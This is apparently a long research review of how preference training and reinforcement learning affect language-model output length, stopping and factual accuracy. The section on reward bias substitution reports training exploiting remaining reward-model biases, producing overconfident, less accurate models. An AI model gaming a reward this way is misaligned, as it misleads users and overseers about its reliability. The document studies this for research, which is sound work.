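Studies of preference training usually report output length but not the probability of the end token. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) measured that probability directly in *TD-DPO*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to act as a therapist in Chinese-language conversations with autistic children, then used DPO to train it not to agree with the children's mistakes. They gave each model a reference reply and recorded the probability of the end token where the reply ended.

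DPO substantially lowered this end-of-sequence probability, making the model worse at stopping. The model's own replies grew from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens on average, and the share with at least 30 tokens rose from 2.2% to 10.4%. Some of the extra text was repetition, as the share of repeated four-token sequences rose from 1.0% to 4.1%.

Lai and colleagues blame DPO for treating a whole reply as good or bad. The preferred and rejected replies in a pair shared some wording, so training also changed the probabilities of words that had nothing to do with the preference. Their method halves the weight of shared tokens in the rejected reply and doubles the weight of tokens that differ. With this method, the stop probability stayed close to its original value and replies averaged 7.8 tokens.

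The length of the examples may also have contributed, since the preferred training replies averaged 16.3 characters and the rejected ones 12.8. Lai and colleagues did not test the two explanations separately. The setting is very narrow, with 912 training pairs and replies of a sentence or less. The result supports the idea that DPO lengthens output by lowering the stop probability, but the size of the effect could be quite different in a general chat model.

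### What the votes cannot settle

All these corrections assume that the developer knows how much of the judges' length preference is a mistake. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves that developers cannot determine this amount from preference votes.

The method gives each annotator a number for how strongly that person favours a stated feature, such as an answer being at least one and a half times as long as the other, and estimates these numbers alongside the language model. If one annotator chooses long answers much more often than another does on the same pairs, the votes show the difference in their biases, but not the average bias. If all annotators favour long answers equally, the votes look the same whether long answers are better or everyone has the same bias.

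A developer therefore has to choose a length on other grounds. By default, the method of Ferrara and colleagues keeps the feature about as common as it was in the starting model, but the developer can set a different target. In their test on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people judged 10,461 pairs of answers, the method removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused, with no loss in judged quality.

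Keeping answers at the starting model's length is a reasonable default, but that length isn't necessarily the best one. The experiments on information and padding showed that people often prefer longer answers because they contain more information. A correction that removes all influence of length from the reward therefore also removes some of the reward for useful detail.

### Correcting the reward model

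Other researchers correct the reward model before using it for training. The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount per token, which assumes that the bias grows linearly with length. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone and found that the relationship was not linear. The predicted score rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly. A fixed penalty that is right for short answers would therefore be too large for long ones.

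They then alternated between updating this network and training the reward model to make its scores uncorrelated with the network's predictions. The table shows how often different versions of a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the human choice. ODIN is an earlier method that scores length and quality separately.

| Reward model | All pairs | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter |
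|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Fixed length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| Fitted correction | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

The fitted correction barely changed overall accuracy, so a developer who looked only at the first column would see no reason to use it. The uncorrected model did well when the preferred answer was longer, as it was in 58% of the pairs, but little better than chance when it was shorter. The correction brought these two accuracies much closer together.

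When models were trained with DPO on pairs labelled by each reward model, the fitted correction also shortened their answers, from an average of 254 tokens without any correction to 174. It raised the length-controlled win rate from 58.6% to 62.2%. Results for a second model, Gemma 2 9B, were similar. Zhao, Cai and colleagues acknowledge that removing all correlation with length may go too far, because people often have good reason to prefer a more detailed answer.

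Causal methods try to separate the effect of length from the effect of the content that tends to come with it. One method, RRM, uses a causal model to decide which extra training pairs to create, so that features unrelated to the prompt no longer predict which answer wins. Ferrara and colleagues found that preference data does not show which features matter for their own sake, so a developer using these methods has to assume which ones do.

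### Reward models that penalise correct answers for their length

Makers of newer reward models have chosen their training data to avoid favouring long answers. Tests by Fein and colleagues in March 2026 suggest that some overcorrected. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, they used a small language model to write a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length (184 words) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model should prefer both correct answers to the incorrect one.

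An older reward model based on DeBERTa, a small text-analysis model, had the familiar bias toward longer answers. It did no better than chance when the right and wrong answers were similar in length, but it usually chose the right answer when that was the wordier one. Several newer models were biased toward shorter answers. They did worse when the right answer was wordier, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one.

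The direction of the bias can also depend on the kind of prompt, so a single number for a model's length bias can fail to show opposite errors on different tasks. On RewardBench 2, a broader test set, scores from one of these newer models (Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B) still correlated positively with length (0.27).

Fein and colleagues corrected both kinds of error with one technique. They took the average difference between the reward model's internal states for wordy and concise correct answers, and removed that direction from its internal state before it computed the score. This narrowed the gap in both older and newer models. The five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The correction also carried over from scoring prepared answers to choosing among answers a model had generated. When the corrected models picked the best of 64 answers to new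 mathematics problems, the share of correct picks rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

### When one correction creates another bias

A reward model usually has several biases, and they are often linked. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that if a developer removes one, training will exploit the others more.

They demonstrated this by training Llama 3.2 3B with a recent reward model and subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, with four training runs for each amount. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8:

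- The average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens.
- The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a worse guide to whether it was right.
- Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model answers in its own words, fell from 56% to 41%.
- Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change.

Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty was responsible for the change. Confidence probably rose because removing expressions of doubt shortens an answer and tends to raise its score from reward models. Fein and colleagues had found that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty.

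The 15-point loss on TriviaQA is harder to explain. Overconfidence alone does not make a model forget facts, and the experiment does not show how overconfidence and the loss are connected. It also used only one small language model and one reward model. Still, the loss is large for answers that were only 17% shorter, and a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed it.

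Lamparth and colleagues also prove that any test on a fixed set of answers can miss this problem, even if the testers know the real quality of every answer. A training method that exploits a different bias will produce answers unlike those in the test set, so a successful correction and a harmful one can get identical scores. The solution is to train with the corrected reward model, or use it to select answers, and then check the resulting answers for several biases.

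Published corrections rarely meet this standard. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers and found five whose correction reduced real quality in at least one setting. For two of the five, the reduction appeared only when the team retested the correction. One of those two, by Fein and colleagues, still improved results for four of the five reward models. Another 12 papers reported better answers after training but did not check adequately for other biases, and the other 13 did not measure the quality of the trained model's answers. Most of these corrections may work well, but the published evidence is not enough to confirm it.

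### Prompts that need long answers

A fixed length penalty treats a long proof the same as a padded greeting. In their dialogue experiments, Park and colleagues used an α of 0.01, which suited answers of about 80 tokens. At that rate, an answer that needs 500 extra tokens is penalised 5 points more than the short one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, judges would have to prefer the longer answer more than 99% of the time for the two to score equally. To avoid this, the penalty would have to vary with the prompt. A method called ALBM does this by analysing each prompt before adjusting the reward.

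Another approach is to put the desired length in the prompt and train the model to follow it. A developer can take an ordinary preference pair and add an instruction such as "answer in at most 100 words". If only the rejected answer keeps to the limit, it becomes the preferred one. The same two answers can then appear in the data twice with opposite labels, once with the limit and once without, so the model can learn that the right length depends on the request. Software can count the words, so the new labels are reliable and take little effort to produce.

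Singhal and colleagues' length-only reward shows roughly how precisely training can control length. The models produced 252 tokens for a target of 250 on Stack, but fell short on the other two datasets, with 118 for a target of 156 and 98 for a target of 120. Each dataset had one fixed target, and following a different limit in every prompt is harder. Length instructions also help only when someone gives one, and most users don't. Without one, the length of the answer depends on the model's other training.

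### How much do finished chatbots overwrite?

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured those default lengths in 76 chat models with a test called YapBench. It has 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough:

- 60 are unclear or nearly empty, such as "42" or "help", and call for a brief acknowledgement or request for clarification.
- 126 ask for a single fact, such as who wrote *1984*.
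- 118 ask for one line of code or a single command.

For each prompt, the team wrote the shortest clear, correct answer, then counted how many extra characters each model used. This standard is strict, since even the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." has 26 extra characters if the shortest answer is "Paris". The team took the median count for each group of prompts and averaged the three medians.

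| Model | Average of the three | Unclear prompts | Single facts | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 190 | 50 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 218 | 51 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 167 | 58 | 49 | 396 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 226 | 335 | 87 | 257 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 426 | 235 | 303 | 741 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in this table, had the best score of all 76, and GLM-4.5 had the worst. Newer models were slightly wordier overall, but across the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation was only 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation. Progress need not make models wordier. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the most capable models available at the time, were fairly concise except on unclear prompts.

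The responses to those prompts show how a focus on helpfulness can lengthen an answer. When the prompt was just "1", DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning first raised the option of asking what the user meant, then described a helpful reply as one that gives facts about the number. Gemini 3 Flash responded to "42" with a list of the number's appearances in science, sport, literature and computing.

Reasoning before the answer had no consistent effect on the length of the answer itself. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 97 to 99 and Qwen-Plus's rose from 267 to 800, while DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 426 to 215.

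YapBench cannot show which stage of training made a model wordy. Borisov and colleagues suspect the later stages, including preference training, but they tested only finished models, which differ in their pretraining text, fine-tuning examples, preference data and reinforcement learning. Long fine-tuning examples could produce the same scores as a biased reward model. Even models from the same family differ widely. For example, GPT-4.1 scored 168 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 76. To separate the causes, researchers would need to run the same prompts on copies of one model saved after each stage.

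## Does reinforcement learning on checkable answers lengthen output too?

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers often lengthens output too. A program checks only the final answer, so a judge's preference for length cannot influence training. Output can still grow because longer reasoning solves more hard problems. It can also grow without any gain in accuracy, because of how the training loss weights long and short answers.

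The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Its responses grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to check its own work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned this interpretation in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They found that the base model already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem" before any reinforcement learning, and that R1-Zero was not necessarily more accurate when it wrote them.

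### How GRPO treats long and short answers

DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, often 8 or 16.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The software computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
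4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. It divides each answer's total by its number of tokens, then averages over the group.

Apart from a limit on the size of each update, training maximises

(1/G) × Σᵢ (Aᵢ/nᵢ) × Σₜ rᵢₜ

Here G is the number of answers, Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i and nᵢ is its length. The ratio rᵢₜ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer.

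If half the answers are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

If two wrong answers have 100 and 1,000 tokens and each has an advantage of −1, training pushes down each token of the short answer by 0.01 and each token of the long one by only 0.001. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, it favors short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger push up.

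The effect on the end token is easiest to see in a model that stops with the same probability h at every token. Training on an answer of n tokens changes the end token's score by A × (1/n − h), or by A × (1 − nh) if training does not divide by length. A positive change makes stopping more likely. The table uses h = 0.002, which gives an average length of 500 tokens.

| Wrong answer | Push with the division | Push without it |
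|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | −0.008 | −0.8 |
| 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +1.0 |
| Both together | −0.007 | +0.2 |

With the division, the short failure outweighs the long one, so the model becomes less likely to stop. Without it, the long failure has the larger effect and the model becomes more likely to stop.

Two correct answers of the same lengths would cancel all of these pushes. The division therefore matters most when a model can recognise from its working that an attempt is going badly, because it can then learn a lower stop probability only for those attempts.

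### Removing the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed a version called Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and leaves out the standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with each version.

Outputs grew longer under both versions as the reward rose, which is consistent with some of the extra length being useful. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had nearly levelled off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter without hurting accuracy. The team changed two things at once, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the division, but wrong answers did get shorter, as the argument predicts.

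Implementations of PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, can have the same problem. PPO's formula does not divide by answer length, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found the division in all five open-source implementations they examined. They suspect it was carried over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every block of text has the same length.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) adds evidence that wrong answers cause much of the growth in length. Models trained on both correct and wrong answers wrote longer output than models trained on correct answers alone.

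### DAPO and answers that hit the limit

*DAPO* (Yu et al., 2025) criticises the same division for a different reason. Dividing by length gives each token in a long answer little weight, so the model learns slowly from good long answers and gets little correction for gibberish and repetition in bad ones. DAPO gives every token in the group equal weight.

Yu and colleagues also changed how training treats answers cut off at the token limit. Such an answer normally counts as wrong, even if its reasoning was sound. They first left these answers out of the loss, then added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to 1 point at 20,480. A correct answer normally earns 1 point, so one with 18,432 tokens earns 0.5.

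The table shows the scores on AIME 2024 as they added each change to GRPO, starting from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model.

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + leave out answers cut off at the limit | 36 |
| + allow larger increases for improbable tokens | 38 |
| + penalise answers close to the limit | 41 |
| + give every token equal weight | 42 |
| + skip questions with all answers correct or all wrong | 50 |

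The two changes for over-long answers added 9 of the 20 points, and weighting tokens equally added only 1, although each gain may depend on the order in which the changes were made. Yu and colleagues kept the equal weights mainly because they made training more stable and the growth in length healthier.

### Does failure itself lengthen output?

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, agree that wrong answers drive the growth in length but dispute the explanation given by Liu, Chen and colleagues. They point out that a longer answer increases both the number of terms in the sum and the number the sum is divided by. They argue instead that, after a wrong answer, GRPO lowers the probability of the end token where the answer stopped, so the model is more likely to continue from that point.

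This argument is also incomplete, because training lowers the probability of the earlier tokens that continued the wrong answer, which makes an earlier stop more likely. In the model with a constant stop probability, training against a wrong answer lengthens output only if that answer is shorter than average.

For PPO, the two explanations are closer than Fatemi and colleagues suggest. Under its usual settings, PPO assigns most of the credit or blame to the last few dozen tokens, so the total credit or blame is about the same for an answer of any length. Dividing that total by the answer's length penalizes a long wrong answer less than a short one. Liu, Chen and colleagues found this same division in PPO code.

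Fatemi and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Under PPO, its answers grew longer even though the reward never changed, so length can grow without improvement in reasoning. Under GRPO, the answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Every advantage was zero, so only the penalty for moving away from the starting model affected training, and short answers probably incur less of it.

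Such growth in length can still lead to better answers. If failures make a model write more, some of the longer attempts will succeed, and training will reinforce them. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that this is why length and accuracy often rise together.

### Shorter reasoning from eight problems

If failures lengthen output, training on problems that the model can sometimes solve should shorten it. Fatemi and colleagues tested this on two DeepSeek reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, by adding a second phase of PPO on just eight mathematics problems. Each table cell gives the result before and after this phase.

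| Test | 1.5B accuracy (%) | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy (%) | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.2 → 81.0 | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9 → 90.3 | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5 → 30.0 | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3 → 51.7 | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6 → 69.4 | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4 → 88.1 | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU, science and engineering | 40.6 → 53.1 | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7 → 58.1 | 1,093 → 701 |
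| Average | 57.0 → 58.4 | 6,848 → 3,119 | 71.6 → 72.1 | 5,249 → 3,149 |

The average answer was 54% shorter for the smaller model and 40% shorter for the larger one. Average accuracy rose slightly, but only because of the MMLU questions. Both models lost between 1 and 3 points on each of the three mathematics tests. This is a good trade for many uses, although some of the removed text was useful.

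*Walk Before You Run!* (2025) describes a more cautious method that shortens answers to a question only when every answer in the group is correct.

### Tests from 2026

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, trained the same model on the same data and changed only the loss. Answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO, a later algorithm that also divides by length. GSPO limits updates for whole answers rather than single tokens, which in practice discards more wrong answers than correct ones. Correct answers then dominate the updates, and dividing by length favours the shorter ones among them.

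They consider the length bias in GRPO itself fairly small, because correct and wrong answers roughly balance. This fits the cancellation in the end-token example. Length also depended on the training questions. Under GSPO, answers got shorter with one set of questions but longer when the team added mathematics problems that needed more reasoning.

*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that equal token weights also introduce a bias. If wrong answers average 1,000 tokens and correct ones 500, the wrong answers have twice as much total influence. In four comparisons, covering two models on two datasets, equal token weights gave higher peak accuracy than dividing by answer length three times, but lower accuracy at the end of training three times. The paper's compromise, which averages over tokens separately for correct and wrong answers, finished first in three of the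 four.

These findings do not show how much reasoning is useful. Wrong answers are usually longer than correct ones. In Fatemi and colleagues' experiments, the smaller DeepSeek model averaged 11,519 tokens for wrong answers on MATH500 and 3,518 for correct ones. But hard problems lead to both long answers and mistakes, so the difference is not evidence that length causes errors.

A better test is to train copies of one model with different length penalties. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, did this with three small models. Accuracy usually rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. The best penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. But for Qwen3-1.7B, training without a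 penalty did as well as the best penalty or slightly better.

Longer reasoning still had a benefit that these scores don't measure. Nohara and colleagues drew many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was correct. It was correct more often as reasoning got longer, even where the accuracy of single answers had stopped rising. Suppose a model reaches the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% over many different wrong answers. The right answer is the most common one, but a user who asks once will probably get a wrong one. Long reasoning can therefore help a system that votes among many answers while harming one that uses a single answer.

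### Reasoning after the answer is settled

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, measured how much a model writes after its answer last changes. They used forced completion, in which they cut the text after each sentence of the reasoning, inserted the token that ends the reasoning and made the model answer at once. For example, if the forced answers to a multiple-choice question were C, C, B, D, D and D, the answer last changed at the fourth sentence.

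The tests covered four Qwen3 models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on multiple-choice questions, mathematics, search queries and choosing a software tool. About half of the reasoning tokens came after the model's answer had changed for the last time. The share in individual tests ranged from 16% to 65%, with a simple average of about 42%. These figures evidently leave out responses in which the answer never changed, where the share would be 100%.

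Qwen3-4B gave the same forced answer throughout on 59% of multiple-choice questions but only 19% of mathematics problems. On harder tests, including AIME 2026 and Humanity's Last Exam, 32% to 67% of the tokens came after the forced answer last changed.

The share is an upper bound on what a perfect stopping rule could cut without changing any answers. The last change can be identified only in hindsight, because a model that has just switched to D may switch again. A check that finds no error can also be worth making, because the same kind of check sometimes finds one. Reasoning can also make an answer more certain without changing it, as when the probability of the forced answer D rises from 30% to 99%.

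A practical stopping rule saves less. Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict from Qwen3-4B's internal state whether its current answer would be its final one. Stopping based on this prediction saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. On mathematics problems, saving 1,000 tokens lowered accuracy by about 4%.

### Learning when to stop reasoning

Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026), in *TERMINATOR*, trained a more elaborate stopping rule. They collected about 110,000 pieces of reasoning and had another model mark where each one first reached its final answer. They then trained a small network to read the reasoning model's internal state at every token and predict whether that point had passed. When at least six of the last ten predictions are yes, the software ends the reasoning, without changing the model's own stop probability, and the model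 writes its solution.

Across four models and four tests, this method shortened the reasoning by an average of 14% to 55%, depending on the test. For Qwen3-8B, the table compares it with Thought Calibration, an earlier method that uses a linear probe. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Test | TERMINATOR accuracy | Reasoning kept | Thought Calibration accuracy | Reasoning kept |
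|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 91% | 45% | 90% | 94% |
| AIME 2025 | 69% | 71% | 66% | 82% |
| HumanEval | 96% | 70% | 72% | 93% |
| GPQA | 56% | 86% | 53% | 79% |

In a speed test on MATH500 problems, the average response time fell from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds. At the measured speeds, that is a drop from roughly 5,000 tokens to 1,900.

The rule is less reliable on hard problems. In 34% of AIME cases, the answer first appeared in the last fifth of the reasoning, and the rule typically stopped the reasoning before that point. The rule also predicts only that the model has reached its final answer, and that answer may be wrong.

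In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Han, Di and colleagues (2026) changed the model's own stopping behaviour. In their fine-tuning examples, a critique follows each answer and judges it correct or incorrect. The example ends immediately with the end token if the critique confirms a correct answer, and continues with a revised answer if it finds an error. The model thus learns a high stop probability after a confirmation and a low one after an error is found. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct first answers and accurate critiques, and at a later stage rewards successful revisions.

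The table gives average accuracy over eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Model | Original | GRPO alone | Long reasoning examples, then GRPO | Structured reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 46.6% | 46.7% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.1% | 39.0% | 39.0% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.7% | 31.6% | 33.4% | 34.3% |

For Qwen2.5-3B, structured reasoning shortened output on MATH500 by up to half compared with the other training methods, at about the same accuracy (70.4%, against 70.2% for GRPO alone). Fine-tuning alone on the structured examples lowered the model's average accuracy from 34.1% to 26.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised it.

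Where the end token appeared in the examples mattered. When Han and colleagues removed this part of the training, the model often stopped too early and its accuracy on hard problems fell sharply. Stopping after a favourable critique is also only as reliable as the critique. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, about a quarter of the answers that Qwen2.5-7B judged correct on the mathematics tests were wrong.

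## Do longer answers contain more factual errors?

Longer answers contain more factual errors, mainly because they contain more statements. The share of statements that are wrong usually rises too, but only modestly in the best experiment on length. *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?* (2024) points out that saying more leads to more mistakes even if errors are equally common throughout a text. For example, if one statement in twenty is wrong, a 20-statement answer has one error on average and a 100-statement answer has five.

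### Checking one statement at a time

A biography can be mostly right and still contain a wrong date, so a single verdict on the whole text is not very informative. *FActScore* (2023) describes a method that splits an answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each one against a source. For example, "Harrison Ford is an American actor, born in 1942" contains three atomic facts, which are his nationality, profession and year of birth. The score, called factual precision, is the share of the answer's atomic facts that the source supports.

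*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind this method: whether the source supports a statement is beyond dispute, every statement has equal weight, and the source does not contradict itself. Equal weight is a large simplification, since it counts an invented criminal conviction the same as a wrong middle name.

An unsupported statement can also be true. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly names Taylor Hackford as the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore marks this as unsupported because Flaherty's Wikipedia page doesn't mention it.

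A later method, SAFE, uses Google instead. It rewrites each statement to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "the film" with the film's title. It then drops statements it classifies as irrelevant and runs five searches for each remaining statement. Zhao and colleagues' method, BAFE, checks Wikipedia first and runs one search for each statement that the page does not support.

They compared the three methods on 786 statements from 18 biographies. Three people with full internet access checked each statement, and their majority verdict counted as correct.

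| Method | Agreement with people | Minutes per answer | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 69.97% | 0.7 | $0.02 |
| SAFE | 84.48% | 28.7 | $0.49 |
| BAFE | 89.31% | 7.2 | $0.07 |

BAFE still disagrees with people on about 11% of statements, which is more than any difference Zhao and colleagues found between short and long answers. If its mistakes are random, they would make a real difference look smaller. They could also create a false difference if they are systematic, because long answers may contain more obscure details, and a brief search is more likely to miss the evidence for those.

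### Why precision needs recall

An answer consisting of one true statement has a precision of 100%. FActScore also ignores questions that a model declines to answer, so a model can raise its score by avoiding hard ones. Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, asked several models for biographies of 500 people. Claude 3 Opus gave no usable biography for 42% of them, compared with 0.4% for Mixtral 8x7B, so the two models' precision scores cover different sets of people.

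Factual recall is harder to measure, because nobody has a list of every relevant fact. A measure called F1@K, used with SAFE, replaces the list with a target number of statements, K:

recall = supported statements / K, up to a maximum of 100%

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*HalluLens* (2025) cites results in which Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. Haiku's scores imply a recall of about 61%, or roughly 39 supported statements against a target of 64. The score depends heavily on K, the target number of supported statements, and GPT-4 Turbo's fell to 66.4 when K was 178. F1@K also credits any supported statement, whether or not the reader needed it.

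### GPT-4o at five lengths

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that wrong answers from a Mistral model tended to be longer than right ones, but this may be because harder questions lead to both longer answers and more errors, as may also happen in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by requesting different lengths for the same subjects. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. Each prompt asked for about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words, and the model used greedy decoding.

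For the biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

To turn these rates into numbers of errors, suppose that a biography makes one statement for every ten words.

| | 100 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 10 | 50 |
| Error rate | 5.5% | 9.5% |
| Errors | 0.55 | 4.75 |
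| Supported statements | 9.45 | 45.25 |

The long biography has 4.2 more errors than the short one. Just over half of these, 2.2, come from saying more, since 50 statements would contain 2.75 errors even at the short biography's error rate. The other 2.0 come from the long biography's higher rate of 9.5%, which matters mainly because it applies to so many statements. In a ten-statement biography, that rate would add only 0.4 errors.

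The average error rate understates how unreliable the added text is. If the first ten statements of the long biography were as accurate as the short one, the other 40 would contain all 4.2 extra errors, a rate of 10.5%, along with nearly 36 supported statements. That may suit a reader who wants to learn about the person, but not one who needs a text with no mistakes. If errors were independent, the short biography would have a 57% chance of containing none, and the long one less than 1%. Even if the long biography's error rate were also 5.5%, its chance would be only 6%.

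This experiment changed the prompt rather than the stop probability, so the model wrote a new answer each time instead of continuing a shorter one. For example, in a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o dated the start of his term as a chief justice to February 2010. In the 200-word version, it wrongly dated his promotion to 2009. A model that continued past its usual stopping point could have a different error rate.

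### Do early errors cause later ones?

Zhao and colleagues used the biographies to test three explanations for the falling precision. One is error propagation, in which a mistake makes further mistakes more likely. They marked each statement as 0 if supported and 1 if not, then calculated the correlation between statements different distances apart. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring statements and close to zero for those further apart. Results were similar for two other models, with neighbouring statements correlated at about 0.10 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B.

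At an error rate of 10%, a correlation of 0.1 roughly doubles the chance of an error, from 9% after a supported statement to 19% after another error. But the effect fades quickly if it passes only from one statement to the next, and each error then leads to about 0.11 further errors in total. Some of the correlation may arise without one error causing another, because a single sentence about the wrong film can yield several wrong statements in a row.

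They also introduced errors directly by making the first sentence of each biography false and having GPT-4o continue from there. In their example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The table shows the precision of each part.

| Opening sentence | First sentence | Second sentence | All later sentences, including the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.08% | 92.01% | 90.79% |
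| Made false | 82.95% | 91.50% | 91.17% |

The planted error, a wrong date of birth, had almost no effect on the rest of the text. This is fairly good evidence that errors don't propagate in biographies, though the test was mild because little else in a biography depends on the date of birth.

Errors can propagate much more strongly when later statements have to agree with earlier ones. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4, such as whether a given number is prime. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", before any working, and most of these answers were wrong. The models then made false claims to justify the wrong answers. GPT-4, for example, wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. When asked about such claims separately, GPT-4 identified 87% of its false claims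 as wrong, and ChatGPT 67%. The models could therefore reject most of these claims, but made them because of the answer they had already given.

In the same study, longer output also prevented some errors. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to think step by step, the error rate fell to zero on questions about US senators and to 10% or less on prime numbers. The extra text helped because it came before the answer instead of after it.

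In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) argues that errors also snowball in ordinary factual writing, especially in larger models. In the smallest Qwen3 model, an unsupported statement was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported statement as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter version, it was 1.71 times as likely. The effect is similar in size to the one Zhao and colleagues found, although the two results seem to contradict each other. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the chance of an unsupported statement was 29% after a supported one, and therefore about 50% after an unsupported one. This 21-point gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2, close to the 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B.

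Chakrabarti's ratios may also overstate propagation. Models make errors throughout an answer about an obscure subject, so errors will tend to follow errors even if none causes another. Chakrabarti limited this problem by using only answers with both supported and unsupported statements, but the subjects of those answers still vary widely in difficulty.

Chakrabarti then used a stronger model's probabilities to steer the choice of tokens between one unsupported statement and the next. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors, so many were avoidable. The result is weaker evidence that the first error caused the second, because the stronger model may have contributed some of its own knowledge.

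### Does a long text itself cause errors?

Another possibility is that a model becomes less accurate simply because it has more text to take into account. To test this, Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies in two parts. The first part covered the person's early or personal life and varied in length, while the second always covered their career in 200 words. They checked only the second part for factual errors.

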